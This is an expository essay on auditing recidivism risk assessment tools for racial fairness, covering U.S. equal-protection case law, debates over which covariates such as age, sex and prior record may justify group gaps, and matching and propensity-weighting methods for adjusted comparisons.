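In *F.S. Royster Guano Co. v. Virginia* (1920), a fertilizer company challenged a Virginia income tax. Virginia companies that did any business in the state were taxed on all their income, including income from other states, while Virginia companies that did business only in other states paid nothing. The Supreme Court held that a classification must rest on a difference with "a fair and substantial relation" to the purpose of the law, and found no such difference. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented because he thought the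 state could have had a legitimate reason for the distinction. The justices agreed that the two groups of companies differed but disagreed about whether the difference mattered.

*City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985) separates the two questions more clearly. A Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for a nursing home or a fraternity house on the same site. The Court accepted that the residents were different but found that the difference had no bearing on the city's concerns, which included crowding and flooding. Neighbors' dislike of the residents could not justify the requirement either. The familiar wording about treating similarly situated people alike comes from this opinion, although *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to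 *Royster*. The paper also quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's separate opinion in *Cleburne*, where he calls a finding of discrimination "a substantive constitutional judgment" that two people or groups are entitled to equal treatment in some respect.

In criminal cases, comparability has mostly been an obstacle for defendants. The defendants in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) were Black men facing federal crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles. They wanted prosecutors' records to argue that the government was selecting defendants by race, and they offered a list of 24 similar cases from one year in which every defendant was Black. The Supreme Court refused, requiring some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similarly situated people of other races but had not. It also rejected an appeals court's presumption that people of all races commit all types of crime, noting that more than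 90% of the people sentenced for crack trafficking in 1994 were Black. But the sentencing figures depend on whom prosecutors had chosen to charge, which was what the defendants were disputing. Judging a risk tool against arrests raises the same problem if police chose unevenly whom to arrest.

Warren McCleskey, the defendant in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), had much better statistics. A Georgia court had sentenced him, a Black man, to death for killing a White police officer. He relied on a study by David Baldus and colleagues that, according to Sutton's *Data, Disparities, and Discrimination* (2025), took account of more than 200 nonracial variables. In the raw figures, 22% of Black defendants with White victims received a death sentence, compared with 1% of those with Black victims. In a model that adjusted for 39 of the variables, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high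 when the victim was White.

The Court ruled against McCleskey by five votes to four. It assumed that the study was valid but required proof that the decision makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that disparities in sentencing are "an inevitable part of our criminal justice system". Better statistical adjustment would not have helped McCleskey, because the Court objected to inferring anything about one defendant's case from a pattern across many. Berk and colleagues cite the case to show the limit of their work on groups.

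California's legislature rejected *McCleskey* in the Racial Justice Act of 2020, which lets defendants use statistics and doesn't require them to prove intent. Chien, Ball and Sundstrom call the act's test the first of its kind. According to FDAP's *Impact of AB 256 Racial Justice Act for All on the RJA* (2022), a summary by a California appellate defense office, the amended act treats people as similarly situated if the factors relevant to charging and sentencing are similar, even if they aren't identical. Prior convictions may be one of these factors, but if the defense offers evidence that racial profiling or biased policing affected the defendant's convictions, the court must consider it along with the other evidence. This approach is close to the rule that discounts only what officials caused.

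Early results still depend heavily on the choice of comparison. A staff memorandum, the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code's *California's Racial Justice Act and Related Matters* (2025), counts only three statistical claims that trial courts had decided after a hearing. Judges rejected two because they didn't accept the experts' methods and wanted examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. In the third, *People v. Windom*, the defense showed that prosecutors in Contra Costa County were almost 44% more likely to add the more serious of two gang charges when the defendant was Black, and the judge dismissed that charge. The data covered about 90 gang-murder cases in which prosecutors had filed gang charges. Sutton suggests that a better pool might include every case in which they could have filed them, because the narrower pool hides any bias in deciding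 whose case to treat as gang-related.

### Letting prediction decide

One could object that prediction makes moral choices about comparability unnecessary. On this view, a risk tool is meant to estimate risk, so two defendants are similarly situated when their risks are equal, and the tool should include any covariate that improves the estimate.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) provides the best support for this view, though its own position is less simple. An early version, by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, argued that it is often preferable to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. The expanded version uses diabetes screening as an example. People who have diabetes benefit from a test, and people who don't would rather avoid the trouble. A more accurate estimate helps both groups,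 whichever covariates it uses, so a fairness rule that makes the estimate less accurate can harm the patients it was supposed to protect.

The paper also includes a mathematical result about a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class, where people disagree about how much weight each goal deserves. Under the paper's assumptions, common fairness criteria almost always lead to an admissions policy that everyone would consider worse than some available alternative. One of the criteria would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications.

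This is a serious objection to imposing a parity rule without looking at its consequences, but it doesn't establish that prediction determines which differences ought to count. Corbett-Davies and colleagues distinguish decisions such as diabetes screening, where people broadly agree on what a good policy would achieve, from decisions such as college admissions, where they don't. Pretrial detention surely belongs with admissions, because defendants at high risk of rearrest, unlike patients at high risk of diabetes, would prefer that the person making the decision didn't know their risk. The paper describes fairness "as a policy objective rather than as a technical problem", which is close to what Berk and colleagues conclude.

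The simple view also doesn't settle what "equal risk" means. In the invented example, a member of group A with the trait has a risk of 30% if the estimate uses the trait, and 18% if it uses only the group. Both are correct rearrest rates, for different sets of people. A supporter of the view can answer that the tool should use every covariate that makes it more accurate, which would include race whenever race helps. Anyone who wants to leave race out of a criminal justice tool even then is relying on some standard other than prediction.

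Dancy (2026) offers such a standard in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*. Tools can raise a person's score because of financial stress, parental neglect, domestic violence or the crimes of relatives. She argues that people have good reason to want punishment to respond to their choices, meaning how they behave when they have real options and the knowledge and resources to pursue them. This standard would exclude some covariates even if they predicted well and no group did worse than another. Applied strictly, it would exclude age, which nobody chooses. So a principle that many people will find attractive conflicts with using a covariate that most of them consider harmless, and better prediction won't resolve the conflict.

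### Looking at the gap without adjustment

Others object to the premise that a gap is unfair only between similarly situated groups. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, contrasts formal equality, which means judging people by the same standard at the moment of decision, with substantive equality, which means identifying social hierarchies and trying to remove them. He draws on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who rejects treating "likes alike" in favor of a test of historical disadvantage. On this view, the difference in two groups' situations may itself be the injustice, in which case it can't justify the gap.

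Green considers a tool that predicts perfectly. It would satisfy both equalized odds and calibration but, because base rates differ, would still flag more Black defendants. He attributes the difference in base rates to past and present discrimination, which he says has created conditions that put Black people at higher risk of committing crimes. He says this difference in risk exists in addition to any bias in arrests. If magistrates followed the tool, they would appear fair while jailing more Black defendants, and so punishing Black communities for conditions that others had unjustly imposed on them.

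He objects to the view that prediction settles the matter, but his objection applies equally to adjustment. In the invented example, an auditor who accepts the trait reports a gap of zero. The tool still flags 150 more people in every 1,000 in group A, and if a flag means jail, their families and neighborhoods lose them whether or not the trait explains the gap. Berk and colleagues connect the absence of prediction parity with mass incarceration, which they say cannot easily be disregarded.

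Still, a raw gap doesn't show where the problem is. If the tool flags more of group A because it misreads their records, the remedy is to repair it, but repair will do little if the cause is that group A has had worse schools and fewer jobs. Green recommends reducing the disparities that feed into a decision and reducing the harm unfavorable decisions do, for example by relying less on detention. To reduce those disparities, officials need to know which contribute most, so someone has to split up the gap by cause. Green also needs a way to distinguish the racial gap from the one between men and women, since tools flag more men and few people regard that as oppression. The test of historical disadvantage distinguishes them, but it requires a moral and historical judgment about which hierarchies matter.

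Green's argument therefore gives little support to the view that comparability is a technical question, but it does require a weaker first premise. A gap between groups that aren't similarly situated may not show that the tool treats anyone unfairly, but it can still be evidence of injustice, and using the tool can make that injustice worse. People need the raw gap to judge this, so auditors should publish it next to the adjusted figure.

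### Who decides, and what is left for statisticians

If the choice is moral, someone needs the authority to make it. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks that scholars don't have that authority. He argues that they can devise a definition of fairness to support almost any answer about how much disparity is acceptable, and that the debate belongs in democratic politics, including public argument outside elections. He worries that developers now make such choices by default, sometimes based on what is easiest to program. He also doubts that an algorithm can be fair or unfair apart from the institution that uses it. Jailing people for crimes they may commit could be unjust even if every group had the same rate.

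Legislatures and regulators already decide part of this question. Nguyen and colleagues point to state regulations that list permitted risk factors, such as age, sex and number of prior convictions, and California's legislature has defined "similarly situated" in a statute. But a majority may choose a list that suits it. In *Cleburne*, a city council listened to hostile neighbors, and a court had to overrule it. Narayanan observes that redistributive policies are unpopular with the American public, which makes it risky for a disadvantaged group to depend on public opinion alone.

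Once someone with authority has chosen the allowable covariates $L$, most of the remaining work is technical. Using the earlier notation, the adjusted gap is

$$\Delta(L)=\sum_l w(l)\,\big[P(\hat{Y}=1\mid L=l,\,G=A)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid L=l,\,G=B)\big],$$

where the weights $w(l)$ add up to 1 and set how much each kind of defendant counts in the average. With $L$ empty, this is the raw gap. Statisticians can estimate the two probabilities, check that both groups have enough members at each value of $l$, and calculate how uncertain the result is. Small samples need particular care. Sutton notes that federal courts in employment cases distrust a disparity that a few different decisions would have reversed.

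Statisticians can also calculate the gap for several versions of $L$ before anyone chooses one. Narayanan cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract, but that they discover what they value by choosing between actual policies. A legislator with no settled view on whether juvenile records should count may form one on learning whether they account for 2 points of a gap or 12.

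Some choices that look technical are moral. The weights $w(l)$ can change the answer when the gap differs between kinds of defendants, as it did in the age decomposition. Someone also has to decide how much worse it is to miss a violent crime than to raise a false alarm. Berk and colleagues say there is no empirical standard for how small a disparity must be to be acceptable.

Courts sometimes borrow the "four-fifths rule" from employment law, which treats a disparity as a warning sign if one group's rate of favorable outcomes is below 80% of another's. In Sutton's example, prosecutors seek the death penalty against 10% of White defendants and 30% of Black defendants. The rates of favorable outcomes are therefore 90% and 70%, a ratio of 78%, which the rule flags. If prosecutors instead sought the death penalty against 3% of White defendants and 9% of Black defendants, the rates would be 97%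 and 91%, a ratio of 94%. The rule would not flag this disparity, even though Black defendants would face a possible death sentence three times as often.

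## Which differences between groups may count

Whoever chooses the allowable covariates has to consider each one separately. It helps to know how well a covariate predicts rearrest and why the groups differ on it. Someone then has to judge whether a court may fairly hold it against a defendant.

Deciding which differences between groups may count is similar to deciding which covariates a tool should use, but not identical. A tool that ignores employment may still give unemployed people higher scores because they tend to be younger. An auditor then has to decide whether a difference in employment justifies part of the gap between two groups' average scores, even though employment was never an input. Most published arguments concern inputs, but they usually apply to group differences too, because a trait that shouldn't raise one person's score is a poor justification for a group's higher average.

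### One study's choices

The arraignment study by Berk and colleagues shows what such a list looks like in practice. They began with 70 potential predictors and trained their algorithm on 21. Most of the 21 were counts of prior arrests for various serious crimes and of current charges. The rest included age, sex, age at first charge as an adult, whether the defendant was on probation or parole, and whether police had already arrested them that year. They explained their main exclusions, which they made in response to concerns about bias, as follows:

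| Left out | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Race | "Obvious reasons" |
| Zip code | Anyone who knows it can usually tell a defendant's race |
| Employment history and marital status | Some people objected to "life style" measures |
| Juvenile record | Youthful impulsiveness and poor judgment need not indicate long-term criminality |
| Arrests for misdemeanors and other minor offenses | Police have discretion over these arrests, and racial animus may influence how they use it |

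Berk and colleagues dropped zip code because it reveals race, minor arrests because they may reflect the behavior of police more than that of defendants, and employment and marital status because people disliked their use. None of these decisions rested on a finding that the covariate failed to predict violence. Berk and colleagues accept that potential biases remain if a covariate they dropped is associated with one they kept.

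### Age

Of the covariates kept, age is perhaps the easiest to justify as allowable. It predicts rearrest. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (2021) followed people whom prisons in 34 states released in 2012. Within five years, police had arrested 81% of those aged 24 or younger at release, 74% of those aged 25 to 39, and 61% of those aged 40 or older. The youngest and oldest groups differed by 20 percentage points, while Courthouse News reported a difference of 4 points between Black and White prisoners (74% and 70%). Age also predicted rearrest over ten years. In the Bureau's *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021), the ten-year figures for the same age groups were 90%, 85% and 75%.

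Crime rises quickly during adolescence, peaks in late adolescence or early adulthood, then falls steeply before leveling off, a pattern criminologists call the age-crime curve. *Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, gives biological and social reasons for it. The parts of the brain responsible for desire and fear develop mostly between 13 and 17, but the prefrontal cortex, which people need for judgment and self-control, doesn't finish developing until the mid-twenties. Young adults also have less supervision than children and often don't yet have a partner, children or a steady job to restrain them. Researchers have found similar curves in many societies and periods, so age is unlikely to predict crime only because it is correlated with race.

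There are other reasons to let age count. Everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so a rule that disadvantages 19-year-olds doesn't disadvantage the same people forever. Race also can't affect a person's date of birth, though it may affect how police treat them and therefore how long their record becomes. Xiong and Gao accordingly put age at the start of their causal model and treat prior record as a mediator.

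Ignoring age would also be unfair to older defendants. The federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment includes age, but in a study of 7,350 people summarized by Palo Alto University, it still overestimated rearrest among those over 40 and underestimated it among those 25 and under. Removing age would probably make both errors worse.

The difficulty is explaining why Black defendants tend to be younger than White defendants. Black Americans are younger on average than White Americans, which could account for some of the difference. But defendants' ages also depend on whom police arrest.

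Suppose police arrest 100 people under 25 and 100 older people for serious crimes in each of two groups. In group A they also arrest another 100 people under 25, for conduct they overlook in group B. A tool flags half of the under-25s and a fifth of everyone else, whatever their group. It will flag 40% of group A (120 of 300) and 35% of group B (70 of 200). The gap arises entirely because a larger share of group A is under 25, which is itself the result of police decisions. An auditor who adjusts only for age will report no disparity.

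The defendants' ages alone can't show whether this has happened. An auditor could compare those ages with the local population's, or look only at arrests for crimes that police rarely overlook. Selection can also make groups more alike. Berk and colleagues found the age distributions of Black and White defendants surprisingly similar, and suggest that in every racial group arrest selects young, unemployed, unmarried men.

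The risk of arrest at a given age also changes from one generation to the next. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, followed 1,057 people from Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. The models overpredicted arrest by 89% with a short list of risk factors and by 56% with a longer one, and did so in every racial group.

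Robert Sampson, one of the researchers, reports in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (2026) that violence and lead exposure had fallen, and that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020. A tool trained on an earlier generation may therefore attribute to youth a risk that came partly from the conditions of the time and partly from policing. If one group of defendants is younger than another, more of its members will belong to the recent generation, and an outdated tool will exaggerate the gap in predicted rearrest rates. The Chicago sample came from the general population, though, so the error could be larger or smaller among defendants.

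### Youth lowers blame but raises predicted risk

Even if the forecasts are accurate, it may be wrong to count a person's youth against them. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, point out that American law usually treats youth as a reason for leniency. The Supreme Court barred the death penalty for juvenile offenders in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) and mandatory life sentences without parole for them in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012). Many sentencing laws treat young adulthood as a mitigating factor. But the impulsiveness and susceptibility to peer pressure that make young people less blameworthy also make them more likely to offend again.

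Risk tools count only the second effect, and they weight it heavily. Using ProPublica's COMPAS data, Stevenson and Slobogin found that age alone explained 57% of the variation in the violence score, while current charge, juvenile record, prior arrests and prior incarceration together explained about 20%. Like Xiong and Gao's figures, these are shares of the variation among individuals, not of the racial gap. Other tools also weight age heavily. In the Public Safety Assessment, being 18 adds as many points as three or more prior violent convictions.

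Stevenson and Slobogin illustrate the problem with two invented defendants. James is 18, faces a charge of marijuana possession, has another such charge pending and has missed one court date. Carl is 40, faces a charge of aggravated assault and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. Both could get the same COMPAS violence score, and the score might be accurate for both. Stevenson and Slobogin object that a judge may read "high risk" as a verdict on character, and so treat James's age as evidence that he deserves more punishment. They accept that youth can raise risk while reducing blame, but say it can never increase blame.

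Their remedy is to tell the judge which factors contributed most to each score. For James, these would be his age, the pending charge and the missed court date. This is easy and probably useful, but judges may already be partly correcting for youth. *Young and Dangerous* cites a study of Virginia, where adopting a risk tool made incarceration 4% more likely for defendants under 23 than for older ones, and made their sentences 13% longer. If judges had followed the tool completely, the figures would have been 15% and 60%.

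The argument implies that a difference in age between groups may count at one stage of a case and not at another. A pretrial decision is about what a defendant might do before the case ends, and blame for the current charge isn't yet at issue, as it is at sentencing. If a court punished strictly according to blame, a group that was younger than another but otherwise alike should receive shorter sentences on average. A tool might give the younger group higher scores because of its age, but that wouldn't justify longer sentences.

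### Current age and age at first arrest

Many tools also use the defendant's age at first arrest or first conviction, which often predicts well. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will return to jail. Of the 100 people it ranked highest, more than half were under 30, and about three-quarters had first entered jail before they were 25.

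But the best reasons for allowing current age don't apply to age at first arrest. A person's age at first arrest never changes, unlike their current age, and it depends directly on police. If two 14-year-olds shoplift and an officer catches only one, only that one gets an arrest record at 14.

Developers have made opposite choices about using age at first arrest, conviction or charge. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) reports that officials kept current age in PATTERN, the tool for federal prisoners, but removed age at first arrest or conviction to avoid any actual or perceived racial bias. Removing it, along with a covariate for voluntary surrender, reduced the tool's accuracy by about 1%. Berk and colleagues kept age at first adult charge, one of their most influential predictors, even though it differed by race.

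Removing age at first arrest reduced PATTERN's accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the other covariates already carried much of the same information. If so, the removal may also have done little to reduce bias. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) still found that PATTERN overpredicted general recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people.

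### Sex

Men are much more likely than women to be rearrested. In the National Institute of Justice's sample of people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019, 46.8% of men and 31.4% of women had returned to custody or been arrested again within three years. For violent offenses, the figures were 18.9% and 5.5%.

The case for letting a tool consider sex is mostly that it protects women. A tool that ignores sex estimates a woman's risk partly from the behavior of men. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that this can overpredict women's recidivism. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) quotes a finding that COMPAS "systematically" places too many women in high-risk groups. PATTERN avoids the problem by using separate scales for men and women.

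The case against counting sex is that a man can't grow out of it as he can grow out of being young, and that American courts examine official distinctions by sex more strictly than distinctions by age. A man with no record may reasonably resent getting a higher score because other men offend. Eric Loomis argued that the COMPAS score used in his sentencing wrongly took account of sex, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2016.

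Sex can explain a racial gap only if the racial groups contain different proportions of women. They do in the federal sample, where women were about 16% of the White people and 8% of the Black people. If only sex affected risk, the Black group's three-year recidivism rate would be about 1.3 percentage points higher than the White group's. Adjusting for sex would therefore make a small difference to an audit of these prisoners, whether or not the scores should use sex.

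### Prior arrests and convictions

Criminal record is the other strong predictor. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 1983* (1989), police rearrested 38% of first-time offenders and over 74% of those with 11 or more prior arrests. Record also avoids the difficulty with youth because, as Stevenson and Slobogin note, repeated crimes suggest both higher risk and greater blame. A judge who reads a long record as a sign of both is at least consistent.

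The main objection is still that uneven policing may have lengthened some people's records. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* discusses a federal probation tool that gave Black people higher scores on average. A study attributed 66% of the racial difference to criminal history and concluded that bias was unlikely, because criminal history was not a proxy for race. The article disputes this. The 66% figure measures how much of the gap is attributable to people's records. The study's conclusion also requires those records to be a fair measure of what people did, which the figure can't establish.

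An auditor could allow differences in convictions but not in arrests, since a conviction requires proof or a guilty plea. But Berk and colleagues note that the vast majority of cases end in a negotiated plea, so a conviction may reflect bargaining strategy, and race can influence the bargaining. They instead kept arrests for serious crimes, where police presumably have less discretion.

Some suspicions about official records can be checked. Critics told the Department of Justice that PATTERN shouldn't count violations of release conditions, because bias made Black and Hispanic people more likely to have their supervised release revoked. Officials found that among people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015, such a violation was the only recidivism for 7.9% of White people, 7.3% of Black people and 7.5% of Hispanic people. These similar rates contradict the claim that Black and Hispanic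 people were revoked more often, but they don't prove equal treatment, because the groups may have behaved differently.

### Juvenile records and minor offenses

USAFacts' *How common is it for released prisoners to re-offend?* gives a recidivism rate of over 80% for prisoners with juvenile records, compared with about 70% for all prisoners. The difference may have more to do with age than with the records, as the rate for everyone released at 24 or younger was 81%.

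A juvenile record is often the only record an 18-year-old has. If the tool doesn't use it, it can't distinguish someone with five juvenile arrests for robbery from someone with none, and it will score both largely on their age. Excluding juvenile records therefore lowers the first person's score and raises the second's.

Juvenile cases, however, may rest on weaker proof. Nguyen and colleagues note that the Constitution doesn't guarantee juveniles a jury trial, and that California has allowed juvenile courts to rely on an accomplice's uncorroborated testimony when adult courts could not. Juvenile records, like adult records, may also differ between groups because officials handled similar behavior differently.

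Berk and colleagues gave a less convincing reason. They said that youthful impulsiveness need not indicate long-term criminal activity, but their algorithm predicted arrests over only 21 months, and an impulsive 18-year-old may well get into trouble within that time. Their reason works better as a claim about how much to blame people for what they did at 15.

Arrests for minor offenses are more suspect because they depend so much on whether an officer is present and decides to act. Sampson reports that arrests for disorder in Chicago fell by nearly 100% between 1995 and 2020, so two people who behaved the same way 25 years apart could have very different records. Such arrests may still predict new ones if police keep patrolling the same streets, but then they partly predict what police will do. They are therefore a weak justification for a gap in forecasts of rearrest for any offense, and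 an even weaker one for a gap in forecasts of violence.

### Zip code, employment and marital status

Where people live may affect their risk, through local violence or the help available to them, but adding it to a model may not improve predictions much once other covariates are included. Montana and colleagues compared a model with six risk factors, including race and family poverty, with one that had 35, including neighborhood poverty and crime. They tested how often each model ranked a person who was later arrested as higher risk than one who wasn't. In the older generation, the smaller model did so 72.6% of the time and the larger one 73.0%. In the younger generation, the gap was wider, at 66.9% and 71.2%, but neighborhood was only one of many additions. Race, already in the smaller model, may have captured some of the same information as neighborhood.

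Residential segregation makes zip code hard to defend as an allowable covariate. If nearly everyone in one zip code is Black and nearly everyone in another is White, there are few Black and White defendants to compare within either one, and the gap in predicted rearrest rates can seem to vanish. Police also decide which neighborhoods to patrol, which affects who is rearrested. Berk and colleagues never defined how close a proxy for race had to be before they would exclude it, but most definitions would exclude zip code.

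The case for counting employment is better because employment can change. Catalonia's prison tool, RisCanvi, uses 20 features that can't change, such as the age when criminal activity began, and 23 that can, such as education, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). Changeable features let people lower their scores and help officials decide what support to offer. That is a good reason to record them, but a weaker reason to detain someone who has lost a job. Stevenson and Slobogin add that unemployment, lack of education and place of residence might reduce blame, depending on how much control people have over them.

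A tool that scores both age and employment can also count youth twice. Virginia's tool for drug and property offenders recommends an alternative to prison for people with 38 points or fewer. According to *Young and Dangerous*, the tool gives 13 points for being under 30 and another 9 for not having worked regularly in the previous two years. A young person who has been in school instead of working regularly could get 22 points before the tool considers any crime.

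Marital status may well predict rearrest, since *Young and Dangerous* cites research that attachments to partners, children and jobs strongly reduce offending. But many people think a court should not treat someone more harshly for being single, and marital status does little to distinguish among defendants if most of them are unmarried. Young people are less likely to be married, so an auditor can account for much of the effect of settling down by using age, without taking a position on how people should live.

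### Asking the public

Nguyen and colleagues asked 234 participants to judge opposite forecasts for pairs of defendants with very similar records. In one pair, both defendants had 15 prior arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. All participants saw the same 14 pairs, but some saw only the defendants' criminal histories, while each of the others also saw one additional characteristic.

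| Information shown | Ratings | Rated "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 854 | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 798 | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and age | 840 | 58.5% |
| Criminal history and sex | 784 | 54.2% |

The largest difference from the first group was 4.5 points, for age. If age had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Correcting for the six comparisons the researchers made raises this figure to 38%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

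A significant result would also have been hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues planned to treat a higher "fair" rate as a sign that a characteristic made people worse at recognizing similar defendants and so didn't belong in a measure of similarity. But in ten of the 14 pairs, the defendants differed in race, sex and age group. A man in his forties and a woman of 20 aren't similar by a measure that gives age much weight. Participants who saw the defendants' ages and accepted the opposite forecasts may have thought that the age difference justified them.

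Only the written comments and legal argument are left to support the researchers' conclusion that age and sex should count and race should not. The comments support counting age, since participants often defended the forecasts by saying that a younger person might be less mature. But they don't support counting sex, because about half of the 21 comments that mentioned it called the forecasts unfair and said that sex made no difference.

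The researchers defend including sex because it had no significant effect on the ratings and men are more often violent. Race had no significant effect either, and they cite studies linking it to aggression among young people. But they exclude race because other research attributes racial differences in violence to disadvantaged neighborhoods, which they connect to historical discrimination. They also assume that almost everyone would object if two defendants who differed only in race got opposite forecasts. These are reasonable grounds for treating race differently from sex, but they don't come from the experiment.

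When participants said at the end which characteristics a tool should use, 91.5% accepted criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. A legislature that followed these answers would allow criminal records and reject age, but someone mainly worried about uneven policing might well do the reverse.

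## Making groups comparable by matching and weighting

Once someone has chosen the allowable covariates, an auditor can estimate what the gap in forecasts would be if those covariates had the same distribution in both groups. Matching does this by comparing only defendants who have a counterpart in the other group. Weighting keeps all defendants but counts some more heavily.

Statisticians developed these methods mainly to estimate treatment effects without a randomized experiment, but Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, notes that researchers also use them to study racial disparities. She divides matching into four steps: define what makes two people close, match them, check how well the matching worked, and only then compare outcomes. In an audit of a risk tool, the outcome is the tool's forecast. An auditor who looked at the forecasts first could keep trying different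 matches until the gap between groups was the size they wanted.

### Finding a match

Exact matching pairs people who have the same value for every chosen covariate. Suppose each group in the earlier two-age-band example has 1,000 members. Group A has 400 people under 25 and 600 older people, while group B has 200 and 800. Using each person only once, an auditor can form 200 younger pairs and 600 older pairs. The tool flags 260 of the 800 matched members of A (32.5%) and 220 of the 800 from B (27.5%), so the gap is 5 percentage points instead of 11. The comparison leaves out 200 younger members of A and 200 older members of B, because the other group has no one left in their age band to pair with them.

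Exact matches become rare as the number of covariates grows. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with groups of 671 and 523 people and found only 23 pairs who matched on six categorical covariates. Sorting people into broader categories produces more pairs, but the people in each pair are less alike.

Nearest-neighbor matching instead pairs each defendant with the most similar person in the other group. A common measure of similarity is the Mahalanobis distance,

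$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^\top S^{-1}(x-y)},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are two people's covariates and $S$ records how much each covariate varies and how the covariates vary together. The matches are the same whether the auditor measures age in years or decades, which solves the problem of units. But the spread of the data now determines how many years of age are equivalent to one prior arrest. If defendants' ages vary widely and their records don't, one extra arrest counts as much as a large difference in age. That is a statistical convention, and nobody has to think it a fair exchange rate.

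### Propensity scores and weights

Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced a way to avoid matching on each covariate separately in 1983. Their propensity score is the probability that someone receives a treatment, given their covariates. In an audit, it is the probability that a defendant belongs to group A:

$$e(x)=P(G=A\mid X=x).$$

The auditor usually estimates it with a logistic regression that predicts group membership from the allowable covariates, then matches people with similar scores.

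For example, among people with a propensity score of 0.6, there are three members of A for every two of B with each combination of covariates, so each combination makes up the same share of both groups. A 19-year-old with no prior arrests might be paired with a 35-year-old who has four, so the people in a pair can differ greatly even though the groups are balanced. Propensity scores are therefore suited to comparing groups, but not to determining whether two particular defendants are similarly situated.

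The same score can supply weights. To give group A the covariates of group B, the auditor counts each member of B once and each member of A

$$w(x)=\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}\times\frac{P(G=A)}{P(G=B)}$$

times. This is a special case of the weights in Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*. In the example, 400 of the 600 people under 25 belong to A, so their score is 2/3 and their weight is 0.5. For older people, the score is 600/1,400 and the weight is 1.33.

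| Group A | Members | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 110 |
| 25 and over | 600 | 1.33 | 800 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 310 |

The tool flags 31% of the weighted group A and 26% of group B. The remaining gap is 5 points, the same as in the age decomposition.

Matching and weighting give the same result here because the gap is 5 points in both age bands. The results differ in the alternative version of the example, where the tool flags 70% of A's younger members and 15% of its older ones. Weighting to B's ages gives a gap of zero, weighting to A's ages gives 5 points, and exact matching gives 1.25 points. Each is the average gap for a different mix of ages, so an adjusted figure means little unless the auditor reports which mix it applies to.

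These weights leave the tool unchanged. Developers also weight training data to change the tool's forecasts. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines this practice in health care.

### Checking balance and overlap

After matching or weighting, the auditor compares the groups' covariates again. For age, the auditor compares full distributions as well as averages, because a group of 20- and 50-year-olds can have the same average age as a group of 35-year-olds. If the groups still differ, Stuart recommends changing the procedure and repeating the check.

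The groups' covariates must also overlap. If group B includes 70-year-olds and group A has none, weighting A cannot reproduce B's age distribution. If A has only one 70-year-old, the auditor can calculate a weight, but much of the result may depend on that person's forecast. Jackson notes that this requirement can be easier to meet when the standard is one group's covariates rather than both groups' combined. Weighting A to match B's ages requires members of A at every age found in B, but A can also include ages that B lacks.

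Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 members of A in the table, this is 857, so the weighted sample gives about as precise an estimate as 857 unweighted people would. A much lower figure would mean the result depends on a few heavily weighted defendants.

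A regression will produce an adjusted gap even when the groups barely overlap in age, because it extends its fitted curve to ages at which one group has no members. Stuart warns that linear regression can increase bias when the groups differ greatly and the true relationship is curved, as it is between age and COMPAS scores. She recommends combining regression with matching.

### Adjusting only for allowable covariates

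Stuart advises researchers studying treatments to include every covariate related to both the treatment and the outcome. An audit of a disparity needs a different rule. If an auditor matches on prior record, zip code and employment because they predict rearrest, the auditor has treated all three as acceptable reasons for different forecasts.

Health researchers have dealt with this problem for years. The Institute of Medicine defines a disparity in health care as a difference in services that isn't due to patients' health needs or preferences. Researchers therefore usually adjust a comparison of treatment rates for how ill patients are, but not for their income or insurance. Jackson calls the covariates that define the comparison "allowable". Other covariates can still help estimate the effect of an intervention, but their contribution still counts as part of the disparity.

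Jackson describes a clinic where Black patients with high blood pressure are less likely than White patients to have it under control six months later. He suggests adjusting this outcome for age and sex but not for diabetes, because lack of insurance and other barriers to care make diabetes more common among Black patients, and doctors can respond to it. He then considers how much the disparity would shrink if doctors intensified treatment equally often for Black and White patients. For that comparison he treats diabetes as allowable to adjust for, because it is a good reason to treat two patients differently. Similarly, a prior record might be allowable for setting release conditions but not for measuring how unequally the whole system treats two groups.

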